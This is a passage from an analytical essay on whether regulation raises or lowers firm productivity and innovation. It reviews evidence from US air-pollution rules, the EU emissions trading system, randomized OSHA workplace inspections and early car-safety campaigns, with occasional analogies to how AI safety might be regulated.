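Researchers can mistake higher prices for higher productivity when they measure output by sales. Census records rarely give both the quantity and the price of what a plant sells, but they do for ready-mixed concrete, a uniform product measured in cubic yards. Greenstone and colleagues found that concrete plants in failing counties raised their prices by 2.7 percent. The plants' productivity fell by only 0.6 percent when measured by sales but by 3.3 percent when measured in cubic yards, although the second estimate, based on about 12,000 records, was not quite statistically significant.

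To correct the national figure, they looked at price and productivity changes in 459 industries. When productivity fell by 1 percent, prices rose by about 0.35 percent. A true fall of *q* percent therefore appears in the sales figures as only 0.65*q* percent, so the measured loss of 2.6 percent implies a true loss of 2.6 / 0.65, or 4 percent.

Price differences can also distort productivity comparisons between regions. Californian refineries seemed more productive than the national average at the prices they paid and charged (1.20 against 1.14), but were less productive at common prices (1.09 against 1.13). They had benefited from cheap crude oil from California and Alaska.

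Survivor bias also understates the loss, because the plants that a rule hurts most are the most likely to close and drop out of the records. Greenstone and colleagues estimated the missing losses from the share of plants that closed and the range of outcomes among the rest, which raised the measured loss by about 0.7 points. Their comparison further understated the loss because the plants they classed as clean were probably subject to some regulation too.

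Factory closures can not only hide a loss in the average productivity of an industry or country but turn it into a gain. In an invented example, two factories of equal size have productivity scores of 90 and 110, and a rule takes 2 points from each. The weaker one closes and the other takes over its customers. The industry's average has risen from 100 to 108, although the rule made both factories less productive and put one out of business. Something like this seems to have happened in the OECD's data, since the firms furthest behind the technological frontier were the least likely to survive. Such a change may be good for a country, but it isn't evidence that the rule benefited the firms that had to follow it.

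### Errors that can go either way

Strict rules may follow industrial change instead of causing it. When a factory town is booming, its plants produce more and pollute more, so the county is more likely to fail the air quality standard, and face strict rules, in good years than in bad ones. That would make strict rules appear to raise productivity. Struggling firms that successfully lobby for lenient rules create the same bias. The OECD researchers checked for the lobbying problem by testing whether past productivity growth predicted policy changes, and found no significant sign that it did.

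Permanent differences between plants can distort estimates of the rules' effect on productivity in either direction. In an earlier version of Greenstone and colleagues' analysis, the particulate rules appeared to raise productivity by 1 percent and the carbon monoxide rules to lower it by 2.1 percent. When they compared each plant only with its own record in other years, the particulate effect became a loss of 1.3 percent and the carbon monoxide effect a gain of 1.7 percent. Particulate emitters in failing counties had been more productive all along, while carbon monoxide emitters in failing counties had been less productive. Any study that only compares places with strict rules to places with lax ones is open to this error.

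Another problem is that many studies measure the burden of regulation by what firms say they spent on it. The Census Bureau's survey asked managers to report everything they would not have bought without pollution rules. Berman and Bui give the example of a plant that replaces an old boiler with one that is both cleaner and more efficient. Nobody can say exactly how much of the boiler's price the plant should report. At two refineries they visited, the company had switched to a better and more expensive crude oil to reduce emissions but had not reported the extra cost. Managers' time is also hard to record.

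Omissions like these make rules look cheaper than they are, while a manager who reports the full price of an efficient boiler as pollution spending makes them look more expensive. Random reporting errors pull the estimated effect towards zero. Estimates are also biased when plants that can clean up cheaply do so voluntarily, because high spending is then a poor guide to what a rule would cost plants that would not otherwise clean up. AI companies would find the survey as hard to answer as refineries do, because when a training run makes a model both more accurate and harder to misuse, engineers often cannot say how much of its cost was safety spending.

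Journals prefer significant results, whether positive or negative, and this publication bias exaggerates effects in both directions. Which direction is exaggerated more depends on what editors find interesting. To check for this bias, the 2022 meta-analysis calculated that it would take 16,695 unpublished studies with no effect to make its average insignificant. But the calculation assumes that the missing studies found no effect on average, and some of them may have found losses. The many insignificant estimates that Cohen and Tubb collected are better evidence that null results get published, though a paper with many null estimates may have been published because of its one significant estimate.

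### How defenders of Porter reply

Porter's defenders argue that many studies make the effect of regulation on productivity look worse than it is because they cover too short a period. Redesigning a process takes years, so a study that relates this year's productivity to this year's rules will include the cost of compliance but not the later gains. Porter and van der Linde had conceded that innovation cannot always cover that cost, especially in the short term. Fabrizi and colleagues describe a study of manufacturing in Quebec that allowed three or four years for stricter rules to affect productivity and found modest gains.

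The American evidence does not support the defenders on this point. Greenstone and colleagues repeated their analysis on plants with at least three years of operation. The productivity loss was 1.7 percent when they counted only the current year's designation and 3.1 percent when they added the effects of the two years before. Defenders can fairly answer that three years is a short time to rebuild a chemical plant, but the loss grew over that period.

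A different reply to the critics, which Ambec and colleagues stress, is that Porter never claimed that all regulation pays, only that well-designed regulation often does. This is a fair account of what he wrote, so a loss in organic chemicals does not refute him, and a gain in paper mills does not prove him right. But it also makes the hypothesis hard to test. Nobody can list in advance the rules and industries in which it should hold, and it is easy to call a rule badly designed after it has lost money.

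Independent evidence supports the argument about design. In the period that Greenstone and colleagues studied, the Clean Air Act often required particular equipment instead of setting a limit and letting plants choose how to meet it. It was also stricter for new and modified plants than for old ones, which gave owners a reason not to modify or replace old plants. Ambec and colleagues cite research showing that air pollution rules made American electric utilities keep ageing equipment for longer in the 1970s, and they blame the stricter treatment of new plants. The OECD study found that taxes and other market-based policies harmed productivity less than fixed standards did. If AI law follows the same pattern, a requirement that applies only to new models could encourage a developer to keep selling an older, less safe one.

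Berman and Bui's findings on refineries weigh against this reply. Most of the Los Angeles rules also required particular equipment or set maximum emission levels, yet the refineries' productivity rose under them.

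## The European carbon market and innovation

Regulators enforcing the Clean Air Act often prescribed the equipment a factory had to install. The European Union's emissions trading system, which started in 2005, instead puts a price on carbon dioxide and lets each firm decide how to respond. Porter favoured rules of this kind. The system covers some factories and leaves out similar ones, so economists can use it to test the weak version of his hypothesis. They can test the narrow version by comparing the system with other policies.

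The EU caps the total carbon dioxide that more than 12,000 power stations and factories in 31 countries may emit, and lowers the cap over time. It issues one permit, called an allowance, for each tonne under the cap. At the end of each year a firm must hand in one allowance for every tonne it emitted. Firms with too few allowances buy from firms with some to spare, and this trade sets the price. If the price is 20 euros, a factory that can cut a tonne for 12 euros gains 8 by doing so, because it then has one more allowance to sell or one fewer to buy. A factory that would have to spend 40 euros buys an allowance instead.

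The carbon price has been erratic. According to *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024), it climbed above 30 euros and then halved in April 2006, when evidence emerged that the first cap was too loose to constrain anyone. By the end of 2007 the first allowances were almost worthless. In the second phase, from 2008 to 2012, the price started near 30 euros and then fell to between 8 and 15. A reserve now absorbs surplus allowances to prevent another glut. It has removed more than 3 billion since 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026).

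### Patents at regulated firms

A factory that burns fuel for heat or power must join the carbon market if its capacity is 20 megawatts or more. The threshold applies to each plant, not to the whole firm. A firm with one plant of 25 megawatts and another of 5 is therefore covered, while a firm with two plants of 15 is not, although both have 30 megawatts in total. *Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) used this rule to match regulated firms with similar unregulated ones and compare how many patents each group filed.

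Calel and Dechezleprêtre found that the system increased low-carbon patenting by as much as 10 percent among regulated firms. Patents for other technologies did not fall, so there was no sign that the system had displaced more valuable research, as Schmalensee had feared it would. But regulated firms produce only a small part of Europe's low-carbon patents, and the system had no effect on patenting by other firms, so they concluded that it had raised the European total by nearly 1 percent. This result supports the weak version, but a 1 percent rise is very little for the world's largest carbon market.

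Results vary by country. Calel (2020), in *Adopt or Innovate*, found that regulated British firms filed more low-carbon patents and spent more on research, though their emissions per unit of output did not necessarily fall in the short term. He contrasts this with earlier trading schemes, which mainly spread existing equipment. Coria and Jaraitė (2026), in *Innovation under dual policies*, put the rise in British patents at 25 percent, but their own study of Swedish industry from 2007 to 2018 found that firms in the carbon market filed no more green patents than similar firms outside it. Swedish firms that received government subsidies did file more.

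Coria and Jaraitė note that a firm can comply without inventing anything, by buying allowances or running its existing process more carefully. Sweden had also adopted strict environmental policies early, so the market may have added little pressure. Their subsidy result is less certain than it looks, because more innovative firms tend to apply for subsidies. Coria and Jaraitė used matching to reduce this problem, but matching can only account for differences that appear in the data.

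The carbon market's effect on innovation may grow over time. In a policy brief, CIRCLE (2026), a Swedish research centre, found that regions more exposed to the market had more environmental innovation, especially over longer periods. It also found spillovers to neighbouring regions and trading partners, which Calel and Dechezleprêtre had not found among firms.

All the firm-level results above depend heavily on patents. Leippold and Yu (2026), in *Firm-Level Green Innovation Beyond Patents*, note that firms leave many innovations unpatented and that a patent doesn't show whether an invention is used. The problem would be worse in AI safety, where developers often publish a new technique or keep it secret instead of patenting it. Repeating Calel and Dechezleprêtre's study with AI companies would require a different measure.

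### Emissions, output and profit

Colmer and colleagues followed French manufacturers from 1996 to 2012. They paired 149 regulated firms with unregulated firms in the same sector that had similar emissions, size, capital and imports in 2000, the year before firms had a clear idea of the coming rules. The two groups followed similar paths until 2005. Regulated firms then cut their emissions by 14 percent in the market's first phase and 16 percent in the second, relative to the unregulated firms. Colmer and colleagues found no sign that the regulated firms moved emissions elsewhere, for example by importing more carbon-intensive materials.

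The firms' value added, roughly their sales minus what they spent on materials, energy and services, fell by 5.0 percent in the first phase and rose by 9.7 percent in the second. The standard errors are 8.5 and 7.9 points, so neither change is distinguishable from zero. The second-phase data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 percent to a gain of about 25 percent.

The average regulated firm emitted about 82,000 tonnes in 2000 and had value added of 55.6 million euros. Buying an allowance for every tonne at 15 euros would have cost it about 1.2 million euros, or 2 percent of its value added, a loss too small for the study to detect. The actual cost was much smaller, since manufacturers received most of their allowances free.

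Even after pairing, the regulated firms typically emitted about two and a half times as much as their partners in 2000. When Colmer and colleagues kept only the most closely matched firms, which nearly halved the sample, the fall in emissions was no longer statistically significant.

Their explanation for the absence of a loss is that firms bought cleaner machinery. Regulated firms' capital rose by 8 percent in the first phase and by 10.5 percent in the second, although the evidence for this increase is weaker than the evidence for the fall in emissions. In their model, a firm can keep its old equipment and pay for carbon every year, or pay once to switch to equipment that uses less energy. It switches when the carbon price rises above a certain level, and its running costs then fall.

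A carbon price can raise a firm's value added without making the firm better off, so a rise in value added does not by itself confirm the strong version of the Porter hypothesis. Suppose that new equipment costs 10 million euros, saves 7 million in energy over its life and ends the firm's emissions. Without a carbon price, the firm does not buy it. If a carbon price would cost the firm 5 million over the same period, the firm buys the equipment, and its value added rises because it spends less on energy. But it is still 3 million worse off than it would have been without the rule. If the government gives it free allowances for its old emissions, the firm can sell them for 5 million and finish 2 million ahead, but that gain comes from the allowances rather than from an innovation offset. Similarly, a company will not adopt an AI safety measure that almost pays for itself, but quite a small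 charge for harm would change its decision.

Profit is a better test of the strong version than value added. Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans (2022), in *The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system*, estimated that the system cut emissions by about 10 percent between 2005 and 2012. Across firms in all 31 countries, they found no significant effect on profits or jobs, while revenue rose by 15 percent and fixed assets by 8 percent. They describe this as in line with the Porter hypothesis. But revenue also rises when firms pass the price of carbon on to their customers, and free allowances helped their profits. The result is good evidence that the system did not hurt firms much, but much weaker evidence that it made them richer. Other firm-level studies generally agree that the system did little economic damage, but disagree about emissions. Colmer and colleagues report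 that researchers found a fall in emissions in Norway but not in Germany.

European governments still doubt that firms can bear the full carbon price. In November 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to give about 121 million more free allowances to energy-intensive industries that might otherwise move production abroad (The Brussels Times, *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*, 2026). Free allowances are worth tens of billions of euros a year in total, according to a fact sheet from the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group (*EU Emissions Trading System*, 2026). Most of the evidence that the carbon market doesn't hurt business therefore comes from firms that governments shielded from most of its cost. An AI company charged for harm without similar protection might do worse.

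### Research budgets and surveys

The oldest test of the weak version, by Jaffe and Palmer, compared American manufacturing industries over time. When an industry's compliance costs rose by 1 percent, its research spending rose by 0.15 percent, but its patents did not change significantly. However, the study counted research and patents of every kind, while the weak version concerns only the kind of innovation that a rule targets. Ambec and colleagues list several later studies that counted only environmental patents and found that these rose with regulation. They also cite a study of American paper mills in which stricter rules seemed to divert investment from productivity to pollution control, so a rule may reduce a firm's investment in productivity even if it doesn't reduce its other patents.

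Lanoie and colleagues used their survey to test whether regulation leads to innovation and innovation leads to profit. They first estimated how much environmental innovation was associated with the strictness that managers perceived, then used both the predicted innovation and the perceived strictness to explain business performance. This let them separate what a firm gained through innovation from what the rule cost it directly, which, as we saw, was more than the gain.

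The result for the narrow version was more complicated. Performance standards, which set a result and let the firm choose how to reach it, made a firm significantly more likely to have a budget for environmental research, but environmental taxes and rules prescribing a technology did not. This supports letting firms choose their methods, but not the view that a price is the best way to do so.

### Prices against standards

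A fixed emission limit gives a firm no reward for cutting further, and it may also let the firm comply by buying existing equipment instead of developing its own. Herzer (2025), in *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector*, counted only five earlier studies of the narrow version, with conflicting results. One favoured market-based policies. Two found that standards were associated with more green patents, while market-based policies were not. Another found that the strictest market-based policies were associated with fewer green patents. The fifth was the survey by Lanoie and colleagues.

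Herzer attributes the earlier results to flawed measures. The four studies other than the survey used an older OECD index that counted subsidies for clean electricity as a market-based policy and government research grants as a non-market one. They also counted patents from public laboratories, which have no reason to respond to a tax. The survey recorded only whether a firm had a research budget, not its size. Herzer used a revised index and data on private firms' spending on environmental research in 14 countries between 1990 and 2015. A one-point rise in the strictness of market-based policy, on a scale from 0 to 6, was associated with about 38 percent more spending. Stricter standards made no significant difference.

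However, Herzer had only 176 observations, with at least one country contributing a single year, and the sample leaves out the United States, Germany, France and Japan. Governments may also find it easier to raise carbon taxes when their firms are already investing in clean technology, though the result held when Herzer related spending to earlier policy.

A larger study of firms points the same way. Gebhardt, Hou and Yarime's *Directing environmental innovation toward radical clean technologies for sustainable transitions* covers 6,550 listed manufacturers in 17 European countries. According to a summary in HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2026), a one-standard-deviation rise in the strictness of market-based policy increased clean patents by 33 percent, counting frequently cited patents more heavily. This amounts to only 0.05 extra patents for the average firm. French firms filed more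 clean patents after France announced a carbon tax in 2012, but German firms did not after Germany tightened its air pollution limits in 2002.

These results conflict with the review by Lah and Kotnik, in which the narrow version of the hypothesis fared badly. But their 84 papers tested that version least and had no common way of measuring innovation or environmental performance. I put more weight on Herzer and on Gebhardt and colleagues, whose measures fit the hypothesis better. Even so, they support only the modest conclusion that where a government can set a price, it probably produces more innovation than a fixed limit.

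### What a flexible AI rule would have to measure

Governments can put a price on carbon dioxide because it is easy to measure. Burning a given fuel releases a known amount, so Colmer and colleagues could calculate French firms' emissions from a survey of their fuel use. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the official registry. A tonne also does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so cutting a tonne in Poland is as good as cutting one in Spain.

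Harm from AI has no such unit. A regulator would have to weigh a leaked medical record against a pensioner's lost savings and a slightly higher chance that somebody builds a weapon. In the first two cases, a court may struggle to decide how much of the harm to attribute to the model and how much to the user or attacker. In the third, the harm may never occur, and if it does, it may be far too large for the developer to pay for.

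The simplest way to put a price on AI harm is liability, under which a developer pays for the damage its models do. This could work well for harms that are frequent and easy to trace, such as leaks of customers' data, but it works badly for disasters. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a trillion dollars of damage, and its developer is worth 100 billion dollars. The expected damage is 1 billion dollars a year, but the developer's expected loss is at most 100 million, because it cannot lose more than it has. Its incentive to prevent the disaster is therefore at most a tenth of what it should be.

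A regulator could instead target test results, such as how often a model gives real help with a secret set of dangerous requests. It could limit that rate or charge a fee that rises with it, and let the developer choose between retraining, filters and human review. The measure would also have to count needless refusals, since otherwise a developer could get a perfect score by refusing every question about chemistry. A developer might still improve its score without making the model much safer, because a test only estimates what happens in use, where people try things the testers didn't think of.

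A developer's inputs, such as its safety staff or the computing power it uses for training, are easier to measure than the safety of its models. But a rule on safety spending would resemble a rule requiring scrubbers, because it would reward the purchase whether or not the model became safer. A tax on computing power would resemble a tax on steel instead of on the carbon from steelmaking, because the developer could reduce its bill by training less but not by making the same model safer.

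Trading would be the least suitable approach for AI. Climate change depends on total emissions, so one factory can pay another to make the cut. But one developer's extra care does not remove the danger from a dangerous fault in another developer's model. The remaining option for the most serious faults is a performance standard, which lets developers choose how to meet it. The evidence on whether such standards produce innovation is mixed. Lanoie and colleagues found that they do, but the two more recent studies found no effect from emission limits. A regulator could keep up the pressure by tightening the standard on a published schedule, much as the EU lowers its cap.

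A similar scheme for AI would first need good data. Before the carbon market began, most countries did not collect the emissions figures it required, and the first cap turned out to be too loose. An AI regulator that set a fee or a limit without several years of comparable test results and incident reports could easily repeat that mistake, or set a limit so tight that no developer could meet it.

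## Random workplace safety inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. This was closer to an experiment than studies of pollution rules and carbon prices, where hidden differences between regulated and unregulated firms can distort even the best results. Inspectors order employers to correct the hazards they find, so random selection in effect forced some firms to spend money on safety. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) measured the effects on those firms and their workers.

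Random selection matters because inspectors usually go where something has already gone wrong. Injury rates tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone visits, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the benefit of inspections. Evaluations of voluntary schemes have a similar problem. In testimony to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) pointed out that members of a federal voluntary safety programme have fewer injuries than their industry average, but that a firm needs a below-average injury rate to join, so members would look safer even if the programme did nothing.

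### What the inspections did

Levine and colleagues studied 409 randomly inspected firms, each with a single site and at least 10 employees. They paired each one with the firm closest in size among those in the same industry and region that were eligible for inspection but had not been inspected. They then compared how the two groups changed.

The researchers counted injuries from claims to workers' compensation, the insurance that pays medical bills and part of the lost wages of people hurt at work. They did not use the injury logs that employers must keep for the regulator, because inspectors often find these logs incomplete and demand better ones, so a firm can appear to become more dangerous after a visit. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records.

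The table gives the changes at inspected firms relative to the others. The interval is the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of injuries | −9.4% | −16% to −2% |
| Cost of injury claims | −26% | −40% to −8% |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

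The fall in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period in the study. Credit ratings barely changed. By 2006, about 18 of the inspected firms (4.4 percent) had gone out of business, compared with about 23 of the others (5.6 percent).

Levine told Congress that the two groups were on average identical "except for the luck of the 'flip of a coin'", which is a little too strong. A Department of Labor review rated the study's causal evidence as moderate because Levine and colleagues did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its names. They had to pick the comparison firms themselves, and Cal/OSHA may have drawn some of those firms but never visited them, since inspectors had some discretion. But the two groups had similar injuries, payrolls and sales before the inspections, and similar trends, so the review still attributed at least part of the improvement to the inspections.

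### How large a loss the study could have missed

The study detected no loss, but as with the insignificant results in the pollution studies, there may still have been one. The sales figures are compatible with a fall of 8 percent, which would be a severe loss for many small firms. The payroll figures are much more precise, but they still allow for a fall of 2 percent. That is about 46,000 dollars a year for the average firm, which had 34 employees and a payroll of roughly 2.3 million dollars.

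The measured saving was much smaller than that, at 6,566 dollars a year per firm, or 26 percent of average annual injury claims of 25,253 dollars. An inspection could therefore have cost a firm several times what it saved in claims without the study detecting the loss in sales or payroll. The study also did not measure profit or what firms spent to comply. A firm that spent an extra 10,000 dollars a year on machine guards and training may well have lost money on the inspection.

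The survival figures are similarly uncertain. A rough calculation from the number of closures gives an interval for the change in the share of firms that closed, from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of nearly 2. Inspections could therefore have raised that share from 5.6 percent to more than 7 percent.

In testimony, Levine estimated a much larger saving of 98,000 to 197,000 dollars per inspection over five years. The estimate includes indirect costs of injuries, such as lost production and training replacements, which the insurer Liberty Mutual put at 2 to 5 dollars for every dollar of claims. But that ratio came from a survey of executives, so it reflects their beliefs rather than recorded costs. If they did believe injuries cost that much, it is even harder to see why they had not prevented more of them. Levine also applied the saving to nearly all American inspections to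 get a total of 9 to 18 billion dollars a year, although about half of those inspections respond to complaints or accidents and might have different effects from random ones.

The California results are good evidence that enforcing safety rules does not ruin firms. They do not establish the strong version of the Porter hypothesis, because the cost is unknown, even though the saving in claims is known fairly well.

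### The federal lottery

The same three researchers later studied a larger lottery run by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspected some of the most hazardous workplaces in 29 states between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures, which supported the study, it covered 13,251 workplaces, most of them in manufacturing, transport or nursing homes. The main analysis, planned in advance, found that workplaces picked for inspection had 3 percent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The study found no significant effect on sales, employment or survival. Its sample was about sixteen times as large as the Californian one, so it is less likely to have missed a big loss.

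In the published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) report a larger effect of 9 percent, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. Part of the difference probably comes from how they treated workplaces that the lottery had passed over. According to the appendix, inspectors had visited 28 percent of these within four years, which makes them more like the inspected workplaces and hides some of the benefit. The federal study also relied on injuries that employers reported themselves. A random inspection seems to prevent between 4 and 9 percent of serious injuries at the workplaces it reaches.

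### Why had firms not acted already?

If a single inspection can reduce injuries for years without visible harm to the business, managers could presumably have made the same changes without one. They may not have done so because the changes cost money, though too little for the studies to detect. They may have overlooked improvements that would have paid for themselves, as Porter would expect. Or they may have known about the hazards and left them alone because workers and insurers bore most of the cost of injuries.

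The best evidence for oversight comes from the effect of an inspection on a company's other sites. In *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017) used the federal lottery to show that inspecting one site reduced the rate of serious injuries at the firm's other sites by 2.2 percent over the next four years, and by 7.7 percent at sites in the same region. They found no significant effect on other firms nearby. Head offices may have passed on what they learned from the inspector. They also had reason to worry about their other sites, because a serious violation at one site could move the others up the inspection list, and OSHA could treat the same fault at a second site as a repeat violation.

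Mendeloff and Gray (2005) also reported that inspections prevented injuries at smaller workplaces, especially non-union ones with fewer than 100 workers, but not at those with more than 250. This fits the idea that firms overlook safety problems, since OSHA has nearly 1,000 separate standards and a firm with 34 employees is unlikely to have anyone whose job is to know them.

The evidence that others bear the cost of injuries is at least as good. Levine estimated very roughly that an inspection saves society $47,000 a year in medical costs and lost earnings, about seven times the saving in claims. The saving in claims goes to the insurer first, and reaches the firm only to the extent that its premiums depend on its own claims. Compensation is also capped. In Massachusetts, a worker permanently blinded in an accident receives a lump sum of $184,512, probably much less than most people would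 accept for losing their sight.

Publicity provides a test of the two explanations. In 2009 OSHA began sending local newspapers and trade journals a press release about any workplace whose fines reached a cutoff of 40,000 or 45,000 dollars, depending on the region. It did not announce the cutoff, so employers had no reason to aim just below it. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared what happened around workplaces with fines just above and just below the cutoff. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 percent fewer violations. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. An earlier draft (Johnson 2017) estimated 40 or more, so the figure depends heavily on the method, but the effect is large in both versions.

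The improvement occurred only where unions were strong, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research. If press releases had worked by alerting managers to profitable changes or reminding them that inspectors exist, they should also have worked where unions were weak. It seems that many employers could afford to comply but did so only when their workers could make neglect expensive. This is strong evidence that managers' ignorance of profitable changes is not the whole explanation, although violations that lead to fines of this size are among the worst 1 percent and may not be typical.

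Both explanations could be right, each for different hazards. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, linked OSHA inspections to Census Bureau records and compared plants that inspectors fined with similar plants they inspected but did not fine. Plants with fines below $100 per worker employed nearly 5 percent more people at the peak of the effect, and their chance of closing in a given year fell by half a percentage point, from a base of about 1 percent. At plants with higher fines, employment fell at first and the chance of closing rose by about 70 percent. These plants also paid new employees 4.4 percent more, perhaps because the fines had hurt their reputations.

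Watson's explanation is that violations with low fines tend to have cheap fixes that managers had wrongly thought unprofitable, while violations with high fines tend to have expensive fixes. Protecting construction workers from lead usually requires little more than washing contaminated clothes, and the average fine for lead violations is 12 dollars per worker. Protecting them from methylene chloride, a solvent, requires air filtration units that cost 4,000 to 9,000 dollars each, and the average fine is 6,500 dollars per worker.

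The estimates are less certain than this pattern suggests. Averaged over all the years after the inspection, neither employment effect was statistically significant, and the fall in closures after low fines was only marginally so. Watson could test only one dividing line between low and high fines because the Census Bureau limits how many results it releases. An analysis of the text of some 200 standards even found that those with higher fines had slightly lower direct costs. Watson argues that disruption to production outweighs this difference, citing research on mines in which the productivity lost to enforced safety work was worth far more than the fall in injuries. If Watson is right, the flat averages in the Californian and federal studies combine gains at some inspected firms with losses at others.

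Inspections also prevent far more injuries at some workplaces than at others. OSHA chose its targets by their past injury records, but Johnson and colleagues estimated that it could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a machine learning model predicted that inspections would reduce injuries most. Inspecting those where it predicted the most injuries would have done nearly as well. They explain in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review) that a workplace with a bad record may no longer be among the most dangerous, and its managers may not act on what an inspector tells them.

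### What carries over to AI

Firms can leave cheap safety measures unfunded for years, and AI companies are probably no exception. An inspector could check whether a company tests a model before each release, who can copy the model's files, and whether anyone reads misuse reports. Some of the faults found would probably cost very little to correct. The results on firm size suggest that inspections would help most at downstream firms, the companies that build products on someone else's model, because many of them are small and have no safety staff. A frontier developer employs specialists who probably know about most of its faults already. It is more likely to leave them uncorrected because a fix would delay a release or because the harm would fall on people outside the company.

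Publicity may work on frontier developers, as it did where unions were strong, because their engineers also have leverage over their employer, since they can easily leave. But that leverage protects the public only from the faults that engineers care about.

The study's measurements would apply much less well to AI developers. The federal figures imply that a typical workplace in the study had more than 25 serious injuries in five years, which is why researchers could detect a fall of a few percent. Leaks of customer data might be frequent enough to count in this way, but cases of AI helping someone build a weapon would not be, so a regulator could inspect developers for a decade without learning from the number of disasters whether its inspections worked.

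Workers' compensation also has no equivalent for AI. It pays injured workers without requiring them to prove that the employer was at fault, and it creates a record of claims independent of the employer's own log. Many insurers also raise a firm's premiums after a run of claims (experience rating), which gives the firm some reason to prevent injuries. Someone cheated by a fraudster using a chatbot usually has no claim to file, and insurance for AI developers is still new. Without claims data, a regulator would have to rely on the companies' own incident reports, and a company that improved its reporting after an inspection would seem to have become less safe.

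There are too few frontier AI developers to learn anything from inspecting a random selection of them. A regulator could instead choose at random among the thousands of downstream firms, as long as it kept the full list of eligible firms, which the researchers in California never had.

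## Car safety and what buyers will pay for

Unlike factory safety, which mainly protects workers, car safety protects the carmaker's own customers, who may be willing to pay for it. Researchers have found that car buyers pay for some kinds of safety. American car executives had decided in the 1950s that customers would not, and "safety doesn't sell" became a saying in the industry, but the sales figures behind it were weak evidence.

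### Ford's 1956 campaign

Ford fitted its 1956 cars with stronger door latches, a steering wheel designed to absorb the driver's impact, and a mirror that was less likely to shatter. Buyers could add padding for the dashboard and sun visors for 16 dollars, or padding and seat belts for 25 dollars. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division and later became US defence secretary, backed the plan. The company raised its advertising budget by 30 percent, to nearly 22 million dollars, and set aside a third of it for safety. Chevrolet, Ford's main rival and part of General Motors (GM), advertised horsepower and styling, and pulled ahead in sales that winter. Ford's managers ordered a change of advertising theme in January 1956, and by late summer the company's advertisements no longer mentioned safety. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling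 cars" (Arbel 2026, *Catalytic Regulation*).

But the sales figures do not show that the campaign failed. Ford sold 25.5 percent fewer cars in 1956 than in 1955, but the whole industry sold 26.6 percent fewer. Ford's market share rose from 27.6 to 28.4 percent, according to Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history for the federal road safety agency. It would not have been surprising if Ford had lost share, because Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year and Ford had hardly changed its own. Some Ford officials believed that the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than expected, though that estimate depends on how good their forecast was. But Ford's share rose again in 1957, to 30.4 percent, after the company had gone back to advertising styling and performance. The campaign probably didn't hurt Ford, but there is little evidence that it helped much.

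Orders for optional equipment are better evidence, because customers had to pay extra for it. The padding went into 45 percent of Ford's 1956 cars, whereas 25 percent of buyers had ordered automatic transmission in its first year, 6 percent tinted glass and 4 percent power steering. This comparison overstates demand for safety, since the padding was much cheaper than an automatic transmission. Between 11 and 14 percent of buyers ordered seat belts, depending on the count. That was far more than Ford expected, and the company ran short because it needed 1,000 buckles a day from manufacturers used to supplying about 50 a month. But Ford supplied both options at cost, so it could profit from them only by selling more cars.

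Buyers also had no way to tell a good belt from a bad one. Consumers Union, which publishes product tests, tried 39 brands in 1956, and two-thirds failed minimum standards, including belts offered as options on Chevrolets and three other makes. The carmakers' trade association, which GM dominated, had opposed a project to write a common standard. According to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, GM executives also pressed Ford to end its campaign because they thought talk of crashes would put people off cars in general. If they were right, a company that advertises safety can hurt its competitors as well as itself. An AI developer that warns the public about dangerous models could have the same effect.

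### Volvo's three-point belt

In 1959 Volvo introduced a seat belt that crosses both the chest and the hips, designed by Nils Bohlin, an engineer who had worked on aircraft ejection seats. Volvo let every other carmaker use the design. It did so immediately, according to Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo*, though Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* dates the decision to about 1963, when all Volvos came with front belts. Arbel argues that this paid off, because Volvo became one of the most recognised car brands in the world.

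It is hard to show that the belt had much to do with this. By Volvo's own account, customers resisted it at first. In 1965 the company's dealers gave Bohlin an award for the feature that had done most for sales the year before, but that was the Volvo seat. Volvo's American advertising was also about something else, according to The Autopian's *We Need More Commercials Like This 'Drive It Like You Hate It'*, an article about a 1962 commercial. *Safe before Green!*, by the business historians Bergquist and Näsman, dates Volvo's international reputation for safety to the decades after the early 1970s. Volvo had record sales in the 1970s, but it was also building new plants and launching new models, according to Volvo Cars' *1970s Overview* (2005).

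Volvo's reputation for safety seems to be worth something now. Fortune (2024) reported that buyers pay extra for a Volvo largely because of its safety, but also that the company's share price was at a record low. The reputation did not prevent Volvo's US sales from falling from about 139,000 cars in 2004 to 57,000 in 2014 (Fortune, 2015). Its managers thought buyers had forgotten about the brand while dealers waited for new models.

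Volvo's decision to share the patent also created a positive externality. Most people who wear a three-point belt today are in another company's car, and Volvo earns nothing from protecting them. Similarly, an AI developer that publishes a safety method gains at most a better reputation.

### After safety became compulsory

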